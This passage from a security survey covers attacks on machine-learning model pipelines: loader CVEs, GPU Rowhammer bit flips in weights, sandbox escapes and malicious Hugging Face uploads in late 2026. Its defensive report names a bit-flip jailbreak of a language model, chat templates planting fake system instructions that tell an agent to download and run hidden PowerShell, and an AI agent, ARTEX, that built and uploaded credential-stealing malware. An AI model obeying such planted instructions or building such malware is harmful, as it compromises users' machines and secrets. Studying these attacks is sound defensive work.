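- In CVE-2026-45804, the library fetched the configuration file and the rest of the repository in separate requests. An attacker could change the repository in between, a window of about 0.3 seconds. It would be very hard to hit one chosen victim this way, but someone who controlled a popular model could make brief changes repeatedly and catch some of the people downloading it.
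- CVE-2026-44513 covers three variants that a GitHub user called Vancir reported. In one, the custom code came from a second repository that the check never looked at. In the other two, the user loaded the model from a local folder, so the download function never ran and neither did its check. The custom code was in the folder itself in one of these cases, and in a repository on Hugging Face in the other.

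The variants involving local folders are a problem for cautious operators, because keeping an internal copy of each model is otherwise good practice. Hugging Face fixed all these flaws by moving the check to the step that loads the code.

Zaban and Shani also found that transformers could fetch a newer version of a repository's code than the one a user had approved. The library printed a warning but ran the new code. Hugging Face has acknowledged the problem. Pinning the code to a specific commit avoids it and would also have closed the 0.3-second window in diffusers.

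The next table lists the affected versions and fixes. For every flaw except the second, researchers showed that the attacker's code would run with the permissions of whoever loaded the model. The second flaw corrupts memory, which might have the same result.

| Flaw | Affected software | What the attack required | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-32434 | PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier | Loading a crafted file in `weights_only` mode | 2.6.0 |
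| CVE-2026-24747 | PyTorch before 2.10.0 | Loading a crafted file in `weights_only` mode | 2.10.0 |
| CVE-2026-4372 | transformers 4.56.0 to 5.2.x | Loading a model with a crafted config.json, with the kernels package installed | 5.3.0 |
| CVE-2026-44827 | diffusers before 0.38.0 | Loading a repository that contains a specially named file | 0.38.0 |
| CVE-2026-45804 | diffusers before 0.38.0 | A first or forced download, with no pinned version, at the moment of a change | 0.38.0 |
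| CVE-2026-44513 | diffusers before 0.38.0 | Custom code from a second repository or in a local folder | 0.38.0 |

### Verify before parsing

All of these flaws are in code that parses untrusted files. A hash function reads bytes in order without interpreting them and treats a pickle instruction exactly like a weight, so a crafted file gives an attacker very few ways to exploit it. If the server verifies a model before any other program opens it, the parsers process only files from an approved signer. Their bugs remain, but an attacker can reach them only by getting a malicious file signed.

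Scanners and safe modes can't work this way, because they have to parse a hostile file to check it. They are still worth using on a model that no trusted party has signed, preferably in a sandbox without credentials or a network connection.

The verifier also has to parse a file, model.sig, but that file is far smaller and simpler than a model. The signature in its DSSE envelope covers the raw bytes of the statement, so the verifier can check the signature before it interprets the list of files. If the operator has pinned a root hash, the verifier has even less to parse, since it can hash the files and compare the result with that one short value.

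Verification covers only the files in the model's folder. The config.json flaw in transformers and two of the three variants in CVE-2026-44513 made the library fetch code from a different repository, which the model's manifest wouldn't list. The check would have caught an attacker adding the field that triggers the download to a signed config.json, but if the publisher had put it there, the check would have passed and the library would have downloaded the code. Blocking outbound connections stops that download. Pluto Security recommends loading models in isolated containers without access to the outbound network or the host's credentials. In *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026), Jeremy Powell, security chief at the software company Sumo Logic, similarly says the controls that matter now are "the unglamorous ones", namely controls on outbound traffic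 and careful handling of credentials.

Verifiers have had bugs that made them fail open. Version 1.0 of the model-signing tool reported success after a failed check. Cosign, Sigstore's tool for signing container images, had a similar flaw, fixed in version 1.10.1 in 2022. When asked to verify a signed record of one type, it could report success if the image had no record of that type but had a validly signed record of another type.

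Trying to load a deliberately damaged model would have exposed the first bug but not the second, so an operator should test each rule separately. One test model should have an altered file, another should have the wrong signer, and a third should be missing a record. The server should refuse all three.

### Changing a weight in GPU memory

Once the weights are in GPU memory, an attacker may be able to change them without modifying a file or exploiting a software bug.

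GPU memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells lie in rows. Reading one row repeatedly causes electrical interference in the rows beside it (University of Toronto, *U of T researchers find GPU vulnerability with catastrophic effects*). If the row is read often enough before the memory refreshes its charges, a bit in a neighbouring row can flip. An attacker can use this to change data that their program has no permission to access. Researchers have known for more than a decade that this attack, called Rowhammer, works on ordinary computer memory. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first paper to demonstrate it on a separate graphics card.

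Lin and colleagues used an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. A bit flipped only if they activated a nearby row at least 12,300 times within one refresh period, which they measured at about 22 milliseconds. The memory also has a defence that appears to track up to 16 frequently activated rows in each bank (a section of a memory chip) and refresh their neighbours early. They got past it by repeatedly activating more rows than it could track. In four banks, they found eight bits they could flip.

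They then attacked five image-recognition models that stored each weight as a 16-bit number. Five of those bits are the exponent, which sets the number's size. In a weight smaller than 1, the top exponent bit is 0, and flipping it to 1 multiplies the weight by 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 would become about 655, large enough to dominate the rest of the calculation.

One such flip reduced ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.08%. Across the five models, average accuracy fell from 71% to less than 0.1%. The test has 1,000 categories, so random guessing would score 0.1%.

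The damage depended on which bit flipped. Lin and colleagues tried four flips. Two hit the top exponent bit and ruined all five models, while the other two hit less significant bits and changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The reported losses are the worst of 50 attempts on each model, each with a different weight over the weak cell, but an attacker wouldn't need all 50. With one of the harmful flips, the models had lost more than 99% of their accuracy, on average, within eight attempts.

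The attack depends on several conditions:

- The attacker can run programs on the same GPU as the victim, for example on a cloud GPU that users share by taking turns.
- The GPU's error correction is off.
- The victim's software reuses freed memory immediately, which lets the attacker steer the model onto a weak cell.

Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on an RTX 3080 or on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a different type of memory. They point out that Multi-Instance GPU and NVIDIA's confidential mode keep different users' data out of the same memory bank, which blocks this attack.

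None of the five models was a language model, and a model that suddenly guesses at random is easy to notice. *PrisonBreak*, a 2025 paper by Coalson and colleagues, describes a subtler attack, in which flipping at most 25 chosen bits jailbreaks a language model so that it answers requests it would normally refuse. An operator who measured only accuracy might miss this change.

### What error-correcting memory changes

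Error-correcting code (ECC) stores extra bits that let the hardware repair small errors. On the A6000, one extra byte protects every 16 bytes of data. The hardware can correct one flipped bit in such a group and detect two. Three flipped bits can look like a single error, and the hardware then changes the wrong bit and continues running.

ECC would have stopped the 2025 attack, because each flip was the only one in its group of bits. Lin and colleagues found that ECC slowed machine-learning programs on the A6000 by 3 to 10% and used about 6.5% of the memory. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reported that NVIDIA advised customers to turn ECC on.

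In April 2026, researchers published three more GPU attacks, including GDDRHammer and GeForge (Schneier, *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*). These attacks altered the tables that control which memory a GPU program can use, to take over the host computer rather than damage a model. They still produced relatively few bit flips, and ECC still stopped them.

That changed in August 2026 with *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which concentrated the reads on the rows next to the target and spent less time on decoys. With ECC off, it flipped between 72,000 and 377,000 bits per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation GPUs. On the A6000, the count rose from 16 in the 2025 paper to about 114,000 per gigabyte. With so many flips, two or three sometimes landed in the same 16-byte group.

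They then repeated the attack on an A6000 with ECC on, in four memory banks, spending about a day on each bank for each data pattern they tried. The hardware detected 94 errors that it couldn't correct. Each one stopped every program on the GPU and made it unusable until someone reset it. An attacker could cause such a crash about once an hour, which Lin and colleagues estimate would take a cloud machine out of service for 5.5 hours a day. Only one error changed data without being detected.

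Even on these cards, ECC still protects model weights well. An attacker is far more likely to crash the server than to alter the model unnoticed, and a single silent error would also have to hit a weight that matters. The host is in greater danger than the weights. Lin and colleagues gained root access with ECC on, using both detected and silent errors, although the attack using detected errors worked only when the host's IOMMU was off.

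Lin and colleagues saw no bit flips on the GPUs they tested that use HBM (the memory in most data-centre GPUs), GDDR6X or newer GDDR6. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the A6000's results became much worse in a year. Newer GPUs may also have extra error correction inside the memory chips, which can hide single flips from researchers.

NVIDIA has since expanded its advice. According to OSG (2026), a network that shares computing resources among researchers, the new guidance recommends keeping ECC on, making sure the IOMMU is active, choosing data-centre GPUs where security matters most, and watching for memory errors and unexpected resets. A driver update alone doesn't fully fix the problem. Monitoring also has limits. Lin and colleagues found that the counter for corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and an error that the hardware miscorrects doesn't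 look like an attack. According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, the team planned to publish its attack code on 15 November 2026, which would make the attack easier to repeat.

### Why a load-time check can't see a flipped bit

Signature checks and dm-verity both check the weights before they reach the GPU. If an attacker later flips a bit in GPU memory, the files are still correct, so repeating the check would succeed while the server kept using the altered weight. Attestation doesn't detect the change either, because it covers what the machine started with. Reloading the model restores the right value, but the attacker can try again.

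To detect the change, the operator has to examine the weights in GPU memory. The GPU could hash them right after loading and compare later hashes with the first. At the best rate implied by Gan and Ghodsi's tests on an A6000, hashing all 48 gigabytes would take about half a second, so a check every minute would use roughly 1% of the GPU's time. Users could still get bad answers for up to a minute before a check detected the change. The server could also answer a few fixed test questions at regular intervals, which would reveal a collapse like ResNet50's but probably not a subtle change.

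Not sharing the GPU is a simpler defense. The 2025 attack works only when the attacker's program and the victim's model are on the same card. If an operator runs only its own server on that card, an attacker would first have to get code running inside the server, and could then change the weights directly instead of using the bit-flip attack.

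## Vulnerability research on sandboxes and GPU access

If a crafted model file runs code inside the server, the damage depends on what that code can reach outside it. Researchers have attacked live cloud services to see how far such code gets, and have searched the sandboxes' code for flaws. Many of the worst failures were in parts shared by every sandbox on a machine, such as the internal network, the host kernel and the software that sets up GPUs.

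### Hosted services in 2024

In 2024 the cloud security company Wiz tested three services that ran many customers' AI workloads on shared infrastructure. The providers have since fixed what Wiz found, but the results show what a hostile model could reach.

Wiz used a specially made pickle model to run code in Hugging Face's shared inference service. According to Wiz's summary, a malicious model could have gained further privileges and reached other customers' models. A malicious app could also have compromised the cluster that builds and deploys software, and attackers could perhaps have used that access to attack Hugging Face's customers. TechRadar's *Hugging Face says it fixed some worrying security issues* reports that Hugging Face fixed both problems.

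At Replicate, another model-hosting company, the weakness was a shared internal network. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* says an attacker could have accessed the prompts and results of every customer. Replicate deployed a fix just over two weeks after the first report and within 24 hours of speaking with Wiz. It found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw. Replicate now encrypts all internal traffic and restricts the network privileges of model containers.

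In its third test, Wiz ran an ordinary training job on SAP AI Core and used it to reach customers' private files and cloud credentials and to gain administrator control of the cluster. SAP fixed those flaws too.

Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* describes a more recent case, in Google's Python library for Vertex AI. An attacker who had only their own Google Cloud project could replace a model while another customer was uploading it, and the attacker's code would then run in the victim's serving infrastructure. Google has fixed the library. A sandbox would not have prevented the swap, but a server that checked the model against a signed manifest before opening it would have rejected the replacement.

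### Flaws in the software that starts containers

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit makes a GPU available inside a container. Part of it runs on the host, with high privileges, while the container is starting. A flaw in that part can let an attacker escape the container before the inference server starts.

Wiz found two container vulnerabilities. The first, CVE-2024-0132, gave a malicious container access to the host's files. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben Sasson and Riancho, 2025) describes an escape from a container to the underlying machine at the cloud company DigitalOcean. The researchers worked with NVIDIA, Replicate and DigitalOcean on the fixes. The second vulnerability, CVE-2025-23266, also allowed an escape to the host.

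runc, the program that starts most ordinary containers, had three escape flaws that its developers disclosed together on 5 November 2025. All three concerned the way runc attaches file systems while it sets up a container. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, trace the same kind of mistake in at least three earlier runc flaws, and classify 13 of the 16 flaws in runc's whole history as escapes.

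| Flaw | Fixed in | Would gVisor have contained it? | Would a virtual machine have contained it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132, NVIDIA Container Toolkit | 1.16.2 | Not reliably, if the Toolkit still runs on the host | Yes, if the Toolkit runs only in the guest |
| CVE-2025-23266, NVIDIA Container Toolkit | 1.17.8 | Not reliably, for the same reason | Yes, on the same condition |
| CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565 and CVE-2025-52881, runc | 1.3.3, among others | Yes, because gVisor starts the container with its own program, runsc | Yes, because any escape ends in the guest |

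The answers in the table follow from where each program runs. Nobody seems to have tested the exploits against every combination. Ben Sasson and Riancho recommend both virtual machines and gVisor over containers alone. This is sound general advice, but gVisor protects the host from code inside the sandbox, not from a privileged helper outside it.

All five flaws also require the attacker to influence the container's image or settings, which a weight file normally can't do. An operator that builds its own images and downloads only weights is therefore much less exposed than a service that runs its customers' containers.

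The runc fix was harder to install on some systems than others. Andronchik and Lokhmakov report that Docker 29 included it from the start, while Ubuntu declined to add it to the standard runc package in Ubuntu 24.04 because the change was "too intrusive". Two operators who kept their machines up to date could therefore have had different exposure.

### Advisories for gVisor, Firecracker and Kata Containers

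gVisor had three published flaws between May 2024 and May 2026. Two leaked information, such as a machine's local network address, and the third gave a program extra privileges inside the sandbox. None led to the host. Andronchik and Lokhmakov find only one escape in gVisor's record, from 2018. Its developers had released fixes for the three recent flaws more than a year before they published them.

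Firecracker had no published escape before 2026, but two advisories then followed within four months. The January advisory, AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026), describes a flaw in the jailer, the helper that restricts the Firecracker process. The flaw could let an attacker overwrite files on the host. antiTree describes a similar jailer flaw, since fixed, that affected only Arm processors. The jailer has root privileges while it sets up the restrictions, so a mistake at that stage can do more harm than leaving out one restriction.

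The April advisory covers CVE-2026-5747, the flaw in the code that connects virtual devices to the guest. AWS (2026) says the flaw affects versions 1.13.0 to 1.14.3 and 1.15.0, but none of its own services. Versions 1.14.4 and 1.15.1 fix it. Running code on the host required further conditions, such as a custom guest kernel, and nobody has published a complete exploit.

CVE-2020-2026, a flaw in Kata Containers, let an attacker who already controlled the guest make Kata's runtime mount a container's filesystem at any path on the host, and perhaps run code there. Kata's developers fixed it in 2020. A Kata pod is also exposed to flaws in its hypervisor. In May 2026, the developers of Cloud Hypervisor, one of the hypervisors Kata supports, fixed CVE-2026-45782, a flaw in its virtual disk that they said could lead to a full escape. Kata pods with an NVIDIA GPU normally use QEMU, so this flaw would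 not have affected them.

### The Linux kernel under the virtual machines

Firecracker and Kata's usual hypervisors on Linux rely on KVM, so a flaw in KVM or elsewhere in the host kernel can affect all of them. Three such flaws became public in the second half of 2026.

*Januscape Linux VM Escape Flaw Affects Intel and AMD Systems* (Underhill, 2026) describes a flaw in KVM that could let a guest run code on the host. The flaw had reportedly existed for about 16 years before kernel developers patched it in June.

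The second, CVE-2026-99312, affects AMD machines with nested virtualization (one virtual machine inside another). Researchers used it to read 127 gigabytes of a DigitalOcean host's memory from a guest, according to The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026). Kata and Firecracker often need nested virtualization on rented machines, so an operator who isolates a model with either one might depend on the feature that exposed DigitalOcean's host.

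The third came out of a public challenge in which the hosting company Vercel offered $1 million to hackers who could break its sandboxes, each of which is a Firecracker microVM. Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai found a flaw in the host kernel's networking code, CVE-2026-99999, nicknamed PwnEscape. According to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026), the flaw let a guest in Vercel's live service read parts of the host's memory. Yibelo also crashed a host and gained administrator control of one, but only on his own machines, which he had set up to match Vercel's. Vercel says no report in the challenge showed anyone reading a customer's files or secrets.

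The kernel's developers rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and had merged a fix by mid-October. Michael Tsirkin of Red Hat, who wrote the fix, calls it a defence-in-depth measure and notes that a fuller check is still missing. In November 2026, researchers used the flaw to escape from Firecracker to the host, according to iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout*.

PwnEscape breaks out of a Firecracker microVM through a flaw in the host kernel, which has to handle the network traffic that a guest sends. It does not need a flaw in Firecracker's own code. This contradicts Andronchik and Lokhmakov, who wrote in May that a flaw in the host kernel leads to an escape from a microVM only if the microVM's own software is also flawed.

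A network policy that blocks outbound connections might not protect against a flaw like this, because the host kernel may have to process part of a packet before it can reject it. A microVM without a network card cannot send such packets, and an operator who uses Firecracker to convert untrusted model files can usually leave the card out.

### What GPU access adds

Most of this research involved sandboxes without a GPU, and adding one weakens each design in a different place.

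An ordinary container with a GPU usually needs the NVIDIA Container Toolkit and the host's NVIDIA driver. All GPU containers on a machine share that driver, so one flaw in it could expose all of them, even if each has its own GPU.

gVisor does well in Andronchik and Lokhmakov's measurements. They tried 14 kernel features that had figured in past attacks and could reach 5 of them from gVisor, 7 from a product built on Firecracker and 11 from one built on ordinary containers. None of these tests used a GPU, so they left out the host's NVIDIA driver, which a server can reach through nvproxy. The score of 5 is good evidence for a model on a CPU and considerably weaker evidence for a GPU server.

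Kata with passthrough keeps the driver out of the host kernel, but it gives the guest a physical device and depends on QEMU to connect it. AWS's paper *Firecracker* reports that QEMU had more than 1.4 million lines of code by version 4.2. Firecracker has about 85,000 today. QEMU's larger codebase means more to configure and patch, but the risk doesn't grow in proportion to its size because a guest normally reaches only a small part of the code.

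The 2026 Rowhammer attack GPUThor gained root access to a host by causing hardware errors in GPU memory. With GPU passthrough, the IOMMU would be the main barrier between such an attack and the host's memory.

### What a low count means

The number of published flaws in a runtime may be a poor guide to choosing one. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted the flaws published in the two years to 20 May 2026 and recorded whether each project publicly fuzzes its code. Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to find ones that make it fail. libkrun, in the last row, is another library for running small virtual machines.

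| Software | Published flaws | Actual or potential escapes | Public fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | About 3,500 | Not classified | Continuous |
| runc | 4 | 4 | Limited, through an outside service |
| gVisor | 3 | 0 | Continuous |
| Firecracker | 2 | 2 | None |
| Cloud Hypervisor | 2 | 1 | Tests exist, but no regular public runs |
| libkrun | 0 | 0 | None |

Andronchik and Lokhmakov seem right to refuse to rank libkrun. It looks the safest at face value because it has no published flaws, but it has also had no public fuzzing or academic study. They argue that nobody outside the project can therefore tell whether its code is sound or just unexamined.

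Januscape shows that a flaw can survive for a long time even in code that much of the cloud industry depends on. Firecracker's popularity is similarly weak evidence that it is secure. AWS Lambda, which runs on Firecracker, handles more than 15 trillion requests a month, but nearly all come from customers who aren't trying to break out of the sandbox.

Cloud Hypervisor had fuzzing code for its virtual disk, the component with the May 2026 flaw, but the project's automated checks only confirmed that the fuzzing code could be built. A security researcher from the Qubes OS project found the flaw by reading the disk code.

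A high count can also mislead, because many of the kernel's 3,500 flaws are in drivers and features that a given server never loads. When a group of serious kernel flaws called "copy.fail" became public in May 2026, AWS (2026) noted that Amazon Linux doesn't include the module affected by one of them. The kernel total is a reason to worry about ordinary containers, which expose far more of the kernel than a microVM does, but it can't be compared directly with Firecracker's count of 2.

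The kind of flaw is more informative than the number. All four of runc's flaws led out of the container, and none of gVisor's three did, even though gVisor gets much more public fuzzing than runc. This fits their designs and is decent evidence that gVisor confines ordinary code better. It doesn't settle whether gVisor is safer than Firecracker, since the numbers are tiny and Firecracker gets no public fuzzing at all. (AWS may well fuzz it privately.)

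Past counts of known flaws may also become less useful because searching for flaws is getting easier. Yibelo told The Hacker News that an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of the reasoning in the PwnEscape research, under human direction. If such tools are now common, researchers could quickly find several flaws in a project that had few known ones, even if its code hasn't become worse.

The count describes the newest release, which may not be the one on the server. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the self-hosted edition of e2b, a product for running AI-written code, had kept the same default version of Firecracker for 399 days. At least 44 days after AWS released the fix for CVE-2026-5747, the edition still lacked it. For an operator, checking the installed version is easier than judging a hypervisor's quality, and probably more useful.

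### When layered barriers fail together

Any single barrier can fail, so operators often combine several. If an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking each of two barriers in a given year, and the barriers fail independently, the chance of breaking both that year is 1%.

If there is also a 2% chance of a flaw in something both barriers rely on, such as the host kernel, the total rises to about 3% (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01). Adding a third barrier on the same kernel would reduce it only to about 2.1%, because the shared flaw bypasses all three. These probabilities are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones, but the pattern holds whenever the shared flaw is more likely than every layer failing separately.

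Firecracker's jailer still confines an attacker who takes over the Firecracker process through CVE-2026-5747. But the host kernel enforces the jailer's restrictions, so an attacker who takes over the kernel through PwnEscape bypasses both Firecracker and the jailer with one flaw.

Running gVisor inside a virtual machine makes the layers of defense more independent. Operators who install gVisor on a rented cloud machine already have this arrangement. Malicious code that attacks Linux would have to break gVisor's Sentry, then the guest kernel, then the hypervisor or the host kernel. With a GPU, exploiting a single flaw in the guest's NVIDIA driver could replace the first two steps. The virtual machine would still protect the host, but not other containers in the same guest, so an untrusted model should have its own guest.

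Layers also give an operator time to fix a known flaw in one layer before an attacker gets through the next. This helps only if someone installs the fix, and a fix for the host kernel usually requires restarting the machine and everything on it.

Some protections don't depend on the kernel. An attacker who takes over the host can switch off network rules that the host enforces, but not rules on a separate firewall. Keeping cloud passwords off the host also prevents the attacker from stealing them from it.

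## Hub scans, interviews and incident reports

Researchers found most of the flaws described so far by attacking software themselves. The people who spread malware through Hugging Face in the autumn of 2026 mostly didn't need such flaws. They uploaded models with malicious Python scripts or chat templates and waited for someone to run them. Scans of the hub show roughly how common such uploads are, and interviews with security staff help explain why a missing signature rarely stops anyone from using a file.

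### Malspark's scan of Hugging Face

On 26 November 2026, a security project called Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports five malicious models, all GGUF, with 2,428 downloads by the next day. Two had been published by an account named Mir2k and three by one named timdedid. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scan included 226,310 GGUF repositories, so about one in 45,000 of them was malicious.

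Malspark looked for suspicious chat templates and for data hidden at the ends of GGUF files. It parsed 572,184 templates without running them, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026). A GGUF header records where each tensor starts and stops, and programs such as llama.cpp never read past the last one. An attacker can append a whole program after the last tensor, and the model will load and answer as usual. This doesn't work with safetensors, whose loader rejects a file if the tensors don't fill it exactly.

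One in 45,000 is a low rate, but a search like this would miss several kinds of attack:

- It can't detect changes to the weights. A backdoor learned in training leaves the template and the end of the file clean. So does malware written into the least significant bits of the weights, which researchers demonstrated in 2021.
- Malicious Python scripts are in neither place. Two other campaigns that autumn relied on them.
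- Some bad templates look normal. An instruction to download and run a script is easy to recognise, but an instruction to recommend one company's products could pass for an ordinary system prompt.
- The scan covered a single day, which happened to be the day Mir2k put malicious instructions in its templates. A day earlier, only the program at the end of each file would have given those models away.
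- Copies on other sites were out of range. On 29 November, KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found one of timdedid's models still available from Ollama, a tool and library for running models locally. KIberblick identified it without downloading it, by comparing the hash that Ollama lists with the one Malspark had published.

Ordinary malware scanners did worse. According to ThreatRoundup, antivirus engines and pickle scanners raised no alert on the live files. In one model, Mir2k had put about half a megabyte of filler after the program, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would have missed it. In the other, the program was compressed, which removed the byte patterns that scanners recognise. KIberblick adds that Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes, which leaves out many model files.

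The download figures are a poor measure of how many people the malware harmed. Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, as Düzgün's article points out, although its title calls the downloaders "victims". Some people will have downloaded the file without ever opening it. Attackers may also inflate the numbers. A fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter reportedly reached more than 244,000 downloads, according to PCrisk's *Hugging Face Pushed Infostealer Via Fake OpenAI Repository*. HiddenLayer, which investigated it, warned that this count might be artificial, and most of the 667 accounts that had liked the repository looked automatically generated, as Claw Times reports.

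### Models that come with their own code

In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) counted repositories with custom loading code on five hubs. Their count can help an operator estimate how many models a ban on code from model repositories would rule out. They included a repository if it had Hugging Face's tag for custom code or contained a file that loading libraries look for, such as a script whose name begins with "modeling_", so the count may include some models that also load without their scripts.

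They then narrowed the 128,487 Python files to the 67,009 that could run while a model loads. Several programs searched those files for risky patterns without running them. The last two columns give the share of repositories with custom code in which two of these programs, Bandit and Semgrep, found at least one problem.

| Hub | Repositories | With custom code | Flagged by Bandit | Flagged by Semgrep |
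|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 (1.74%) | 7.70% | 4.60% |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 (3.20%) | 31.92% | 4.54% |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 (4.65%) | 6.73% | 15.94% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 (100%) | 75.00% | 12.50% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 (100%) | 46.15% | 38.46% |

Both programs flag careless code, not malware, and many of the flags are trivial. On Hugging Face, 78% of Bandit's findings were `assert` statements, which stop a program if a condition is false. Bandit's most common high-severity finding there appeared only 56 times. Semgrep's results are more worrying, because about two-thirds of the weaknesses it classified on Hugging Face involved unsafe ways of loading saved data, mostly with pickle.

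More than 98% of the repositories on Hugging Face have no custom code, so a ban on it would cause most operators little trouble. It would probably cause more for those who run language models. Text generation accounts for 64.4% of Hugging Face's models with custom code, and Siddiq and colleagues use the very popular DeepSeek-R1 as their example of a model that comes with a script. New models often need code that the standard libraries don't have yet. The number of repositories with custom code created on Hugging Face each month rose from dozens in late 2022 to a peak of 4,898 in April 2025.

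Siddiq and colleagues also tried four scanners used to check models, including the antivirus program ClamAV and picklescan. None found anything in the code that runs at load time. This is weak evidence that this code is safe, since the scanners mainly examine saved weight files.

### Who signs, and who checks

Zahan and colleagues found that at most 0.5% of packages on npm and PyPI, the main registries for JavaScript and Python, had signed releases. A 2024 study of registries by Schorlemmer and colleagues supported that figure and found that signing was more common where a registry's policies encouraged it. Both studies came before OMS, and nobody seems to have published a newer count covering NGC, Kaggle (another model host) and Hugging Face. NVIDIA signs every model it publishes in NGC, so the share there should be high, but there is little basis for estimating the share on Hugging Face.

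A signature is useful only if someone checks it. Kalu, Singla and colleagues (2025), in *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security*, interviewed 18 security practitioners at 13 organisations. All 18 said their organisations sign their finished products. Fourteen said their teams sign the output of their build systems, but only two, both at the same organisation, said anyone verifies that signature before the software is used. Fourteen said their teams sign changes to source code, and three of those said anyone verifies the signatures.

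Only three interviewees said their teams verify signatures on third-party components, and all three described this as optional. A loader that refuses unsigned models would therefore be stricter than usual practice at these organisations, although the interviews were about software in general rather than models.

The interviewees gave several reasons for skipping verification:

- Nothing goes wrong when they skip it. One said, "If somebody stopped signing their commits, I don't think much would really happen."
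- Open-source components seldom have signatures, so a check would usually have nothing to verify. An interviewee at a technology company expected signatures on commercial software but probably not on open-source software.
- A stranger's signature doesn't establish trust. A team that accepts outside contributions still has to review the code, whether or not the contributor signed it.
- They trust other methods more, including code review, vulnerability scans, rebuilding a component from its source and keeping internal copies.
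- Keys are a nuisance. Key management was the problem they reported most often, and it includes getting the public key to the people who need it.

These reasons are fairly good for source code, which a team can read, but much weaker for model weights. Nobody can spot a few wrong values by reading 1.56 terabytes of numbers, and hardly any operator could rebuild Kimi K3 from its training data. An internal copy helps only if nobody has altered it.

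The 18 interviewees probably take signing more seriously than most people. Kalu and colleagues recruited six of them from the organising committee of a cloud software conference, and 13 of the 18 led or worked in teams responsible for security controls. If verification is rare even in this group, it is probably rarer elsewhere. Nguyen and colleagues found no pattern of checking a model's origin in the open-source code they examined, which also suggests that verification is rare outside this group.

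Hard-to-use tools could explain some of this. In *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing*, Kalu, Okorafor and colleagues used interviews with 17 practitioners to study Sigstore's usability. These appear to be the same interviews with one person left out, because the job levels and years of experience match, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent evidence.

Eight of the 17 interviewees praised Sigstore for being easy to use, and one noted that signing and verifying take a single command each. Six people complained about the public log, six about speed and usage limits, and six about the documentation. Some worried that the log would reveal sensitive details about their companies' software. Others wanted to use Sigstore on networks without an internet connection. That complaint may be partly out of date for models, since OMS bundles allow offline checks.

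Only eight interviewees used the log, and three of those were still trying it out. The interviewees hardly mentioned monitoring the log for misuse of their accounts, and one said that doing so took too much effort.

Major attacks and new regulations seemed to have little effect on whether organisations adopted signing. An operator who wants weights verified will probably have to build the check into the loader, because engineers who have to remember a separate step may drop it when skipping it seems to have no consequences.

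### Malicious models in late 2026

#### A template armed after upload

Mir2k was a new account. According to ThreatRoundup, it created 14 repositories on 22 November, 12 of them empty and named after models that people expected soon. It uploaded its two real models on 22 and 24 November. Each had a Windows program hidden after the last tensor, but the chat templates were clean.

On 26 November, Mir2k replaced both templates with ones that inserted a system message telling the model to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language. Loading the model was harmless by itself, but if a user copied and ran the line, it searched the user's folders for the largest GGUF file, extracted the hidden program and started it. The program could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and the webcam, and mine cryptocurrency when the computer was idle.

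Düzgün found no earlier public report of this combination, although researchers had already demonstrated both parts. Anyone who reviewed the template in the first few days would have found nothing wrong with it. Someone who downloaded the model then still has the hidden program, but not the instruction that starts it.

The timdedid models were aimed at AI agents. When the user's message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction for an agent with PowerShell access to download a script and run it in a hidden window. The attack would work only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run the command. Malspark couldn't recover the script, so nobody has reported what it did. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November.

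#### Credential stealers built by an AI agent

On 24 November, JFrog reported a fake model called llama-3.2-1b-tuned, which ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes in detail. The model's config.json pointed to malicious Python scripts, which ran before any weights loaded if the user had turned on `trust_remote_code`. The model also had two malicious pickle files and a chat template that tried to break out of Jinja, in case that option was off. Current versions of PyTorch block the pickle files by default. Hugging Face's transformers library blocks the template attack, but an inference server that runs templates in Jinja without its restricted mode doesn't.

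The code was written for servers. It collected the pod's Kubernetes token and environment variables, where many servers keep passwords and access tokens. It saved them as a new file in the attacker's Hugging Face repository. A firewall might not distinguish this upload from normal traffic between an inference server and the hub.

JFrog concluded that an AI agent called ARTEX had built and uploaded the model. The agent tested the code on its own machine 14 seconds after the upload and published its own API key and database password. Five hours later, the same account published a second model that had no weights, and Hugging Face's scanners gave no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. JFrog found no stolen data from a real victim, so the incident is evidence only of what attackers are trying.

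#### Fake Qwen2 models that mined cryptocurrency

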